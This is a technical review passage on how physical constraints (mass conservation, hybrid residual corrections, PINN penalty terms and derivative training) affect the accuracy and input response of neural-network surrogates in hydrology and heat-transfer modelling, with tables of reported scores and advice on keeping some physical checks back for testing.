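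In *On strictly enforced mass conservation constraints for modelling the Rainfall-Runoff process*, Frame, Kratzert and colleagues (2023) tested the idea on 530 US catchments with two rainfall records, Daymet and NLDAS, whose long-term totals differ. They compared an ordinary LSTM, the mass-conserving MC-LSTM and the process-based SAC-SMA. The table gives the models' median scores over ten test years.

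| Rainfall record | Score | LSTM | MC-LSTM | SAC-SMA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Daymet | NSE | 0.77 | 0.76 | 0.65 |
| Daymet | KGE | 0.76 | 0.76 | 0.59 |
| NLDAS | NSE | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.67 |
| NLDAS | KGE | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.68 |

With Daymet, SAC-SMA predicted far too much flow in the eastern United States, which suggests that Daymet overstates the rain there. Both networks learned to compensate, and both did better with Daymet than with NLDAS. The MC-LSTM could compensate because it can send surplus water to its loss cell, but it has no way to add water that the gauges missed.

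Frame and colleagues conclude that conservation reduces skill but explains only a small part of SAC-SMA's deficit. The median scores support this, but mutual information, which measures how much information the predictions contain about the observed flow, gives less clear support. With Daymet and all catchments pooled, it was 0.40 for the LSTM, 0.37 for the MC-LSTM and 0.33 for SAC-SMA. Relative to the LSTM, the conserving network therefore lost about 40% as much information as SAC-SMA did. This is an upper bound on the loss caused by conservation, because the two networks also differ in other ways.

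A small loss of accuracy may be worth accepting where water must be conserved, as in a climate model that simulates centuries. But conservation alone did not correct the MC-LSTM's response to warming around the Great Lakes, which also required a limit on evaporation.

### Learning the correction to a trusted formula

A hybrid model starts from an established formula and trains a network only on what the formula gets wrong:

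residual = measured value − formula's value

prediction = formula's value + network's estimate of the residual

*A Three-Stage Bayesian Transfer Learning Framework to Improve Predictions in Data-Scarce Domains* (2025) repeats a common argument for this design, that the model keeps much of the formula's physical behaviour. The two-input example shows that this depends on keeping the correction small. If the formula is 1.8·x1, the residual is 0.2·x1. A training method that penalises large coefficients splits the residual evenly between the two inputs, and the hybrid becomes 1.9·x1 + 0.1·x2. The same method without the formula gives x1 + x2, so the hybrid's false slope on x2 is a tenth as large. An ordinary least-squares fit has no such penalty and gives exactly the same final model with or without the formula.

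Hybrids are especially useful when data are scarce. Furlong, Zhao and colleagues cite an earlier experiment with only nine training points, in which a plain network had an error of 48% while two hybrids stayed below 6.4%. In their own study of dryout, where the film of water on the tube wall disappears, the best hybrid had an average error of 1.8%, and every hybrid did better than its plain counterpart. These error scores do not show how the predictions respond to each input.

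The rod-bundle study provides some evidence about how to respond when a surrogate fails. Furlong and colleagues ran three formula-based methods and three machine-learning models on eight tests of a 25-rod bundle. The last column gives the average size of the error in the critical heat flux.

| Model | Type | Average error (%) |
|---|---|---|
| W-3 formula | conventional | 24.9 |
| Bowring formula | conventional | 24.4 |
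| Look-up table | conventional | 21.3 |
| Network alone | learned | 14.8 |
| Bowring formula + network | hybrid | 16.8 |
| Look-up table + network | hybrid | 6.4 |

The researchers report a 1.3% error for the last model, but overestimates and underestimates cancel in that figure. The model also overestimated the limit in six of the eight tests, which is the dangerous direction.

They then plotted the safety margin along the hottest channel for one test. The two hybrids' curves had nearly the same shape as those of their base methods, shifted upwards, while the plain network's curve wandered, particularly in the middle of the bundle. This agrees with the argument for hybrids, but pressure, flow and quality all change together along a channel, so the plot doesn't show how each model responds to a sweep of one input alone. A hybrid that follows its base method also reproduces that method's errors.

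### Penalties on violated equations

A physics-informed neural network (PINN) is trained to satisfy an equation as well as to match data. For the Burgers equation, a simple model of a viscous flow, the residual is the amount by which the network's velocity u fails to satisfy it:

R = ∂u/∂t + u·∂u/∂x − ν·∂²u/∂x²

Here ν is the viscosity. The loss function, which training tries to make as small as possible, adds the squared residual to the ordinary error:

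loss = (1/N)·Σ (ŷ_i − y_i)² + λ·(1/M)·Σ R_j²

The first sum covers the N data points, and the second covers M points that need no measurements. A large λ gives more weight to the equation than to the data.

Boiling has no equally simple equation for the critical heat flux, so Ahmed, Gatti and Zio (2025), in *Prediction of Critical Heat Flux in Vertical Tubes by Physics-informed Neural Networks*, used the W-3 formula instead. They penalized one network for differences between its predictions and the formula's, and another for differences between their slopes with respect to each input. They chose the penalty weight λ by cross-validated accuracy, which gave 0.04 for the first network and 0.001 for the second.

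| Model | Root-mean-square error (%) | Mean absolute error (%) | Within 20% of measurement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain network | 16.61 | 10.13 | 88.20% |
| Penalty on values | 17.00 | 10.09 | 88.16% |
| Penalty on slopes | 16.38 | 10.29 | 87.08% |

Ahmed and colleagues conclude that the physics improved the predictions, but the three rows are almost the same, and each network is best in one column. They report no sweeps, so the effect on the response is unknown. Choosing λ by accuracy tends to switch the physics off whenever it conflicts with the data. Some conflict is likely, since W-3 is valid only from about 6.9 to 15.9 MPa and the public tests run from 0.1 to 20 MPa.

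Some penalties require no physical equation. Anirudh, Thiagarajan and colleagues (2019), in *Improved Surrogates in Inertial Confinement Fusion with Manifold and Cycle Consistencies*, noted that a network's response to a single input is often unintuitive. They trained a second network to recover the inputs from the outputs, then penalised the surrogate when the recovered inputs differed from the originals. This improved accuracy, especially with little data. However, the second network learns from the same data as the first, so if two inputs always vary together in those data, it can recover both without having learned which one affects the outputs.

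### Does a PINN represent the mechanism?

A small residual shows that the predictions nearly satisfy the equation at the points tested. In *A Graph-Based Inspection and Intervention Tool for Assessing Mechanistic Learning in PINNs*, Patkhedkar, Lakhani and colleagues (2026) asked whether parts of the network also correspond to physical quantities such as viscosity. They trained a PINN on the Burgers equation for times from 0 to 1. Their tool increased all the weights in one layer by a random percentage, typically around 10%, and recorded which physical quantities changed and in which direction. They repeated this 100 times for each of the network's seven hidden layers.

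One layer had the largest effect on the quantity that stands for viscosity in 69 of the 100 repeats, but increasing its weights usually changed the flow in the opposite way from higher viscosity. For each of the six other quantities, the leading layer ranked first in only 23 to 35 repeats, compared with about 14 expected by chance. When the researchers restricted the analysis to times from 0.5 to 0.8, still within the training period, the leading layer stayed the same for only two of the seven quantities. The average residual was smaller in that window than over the whole period, but the prediction error was larger, at 5.4% against 3.9%.

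Beyond the training period, for times from 1 to 2, the error rose to 32%. A second PINN, for a damped spring, had an error of 1.1% in training but failed more severely afterward. The true motion died away, but the predicted spring came to rest at a displaced position.

These interventions revealed no separate, correctly behaving representation of viscosity, but they are weak evidence that training did not produce one. Viscosity was constant throughout training and was not an input, so nothing in training required the network to represent it separately, and enlarging a layer's weights is not equivalent to increasing the fluid's viscosity. The test covered one trained network for each of two simple systems, and most of the leading layers were ahead by small margins. If a PINN took viscosity as an input, an engineer could check its response to viscosity directly by varying it over a range.

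### Training on derivatives

Derivative training corrects the gradient directly by including the right gradient in the training data. It is also called Sobolev training, after the mathematician Sergei Sobolev, who is not the Sobol' of the sensitivity indices. The loss function is

loss = (1/N)·Σ (ŷ_i − y_i)² + λ·(1/N)·Σ ‖∇ŷ_i − ∇y_i‖²

where ∇y_i contains the true rates of change of the output with respect to every input at case i. In the two-input example, 3·x1 − x2 has a value error of only 0.0025, which noise can easily hide. Its gradient is (3, −1) and the true one is (2, 0), so the derivative term is 1² + 1² = 2, or 800 times as large. The data need no new combinations of x1 and x2, because the gradient already contains the effect of changing each input alone.

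Training a surrogate to match gradients requires the true gradients, which laboratory tests do not supply. *Towards Sobolev Pruning* (2023) calculates them with adjoint differentiation of the reference model, and *Sobolev neural network with residual weighting as a surrogate* (2024) recommends training on gradients in mechanics when they take little computation to obtain. *Sensitivity-Constrained Fourier Neural Operators for Forward and Inverse Problems* (2025) uses the solution's sensitivity to physical parameters, which matters when estimating those parameters from observations. According to *Operator Surrogates* (2026), a survey, gradient information can also make predictions much more accurate, but *Performance of Neural and Polynomial Operator Surrogates* (2026) notes that the training data take more computation to generate.

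*Derivative-Informed Training of Neural Operators On-the-Fly via Sketched Tangent Consistency* (2026) compared the gradient error of a plain Fourier neural operator (the FNO design in the convection experiment) with that of two derivative-trained versions. One learned from derivatives that a solver had computed beforehand, and the other enforced them during training. The test compared each surrogate's rate of change along random directions in the input space with the solver's.

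Both versions greatly reduced the gradient error for the Allen–Cahn equation, which describes how two phases of a material separate. They also reduced it at all three training-set sizes for the Helmholtz equation, which describes waves. But for the Burgers equation with 512 training cases, the relative gradient error was 74% for the on-the-fly version and 178% for the precomputed one. An error above 100% is worse than predicting no response at all. A surrogate trained on derivatives therefore needs the same gradient test as any other.

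The adjoint that Chen and colleagues used to test their four convection networks could also supply derivatives for training. Retraining the networks on those derivatives would show how much of the gradient error comes from the training objective.

### Keeping some physical checks back

When a surrogate has been built or trained to give an expected response, passing a test of that response is weak evidence about the rest of the model. The MC-LSTM conserves water by design, whatever it has learned, so a correct water balance is evidence only that the balance was coded correctly. If training instead penalizes departures from the expected response, passing the test shows that training met its target at the points tested.

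Furlong, Zhao and colleagues avoided the same problem with data. They chose not to build a hybrid on the look-up table because its makers had used the measurements on which the hybrid would be tested. The later bundle study used the table as a base, so its scores on held-out tubes are open to this objection. The objection doesn't apply to its scores on bundles, because the table was built only from tube data.

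Engineers can treat physical knowledge as they treat data, using some of it in training and keeping the rest for testing. The checks they keep must not follow automatically from the ones they used:

| Built into training | Passes almost automatically | Still informative |
|---|---|---|
| Water is conserved | The water balance | How much flow falls under warming |
| Concrete strength falls as water rises | The sign of the sweep | Whether strength falls by about a third between ratios of 0.4 and 0.6 |
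| Heat-flux slopes match the W-3 formula | Slopes close to the training tests | Predictions for tubes with uneven heating |
| Gradients match the simulator's | Gradients at similar states | The response to a large change, run in the simulator |

If the rules that guided a search for faults are also used to score the retrained model, the score is bound to improve. A rule that played no part in the search gives better evidence of whether retraining helped.

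A held-back check also works only once. An engineer who retrains the surrogate because it failed the check has used that check for training, even without adding it to the loss function, and needs another one to test the retrained surrogate. Most problems have only a handful of well-established responses to check against, so the engineer soon needs new simulator runs or measurements in which one input changes and the others stay fixed.
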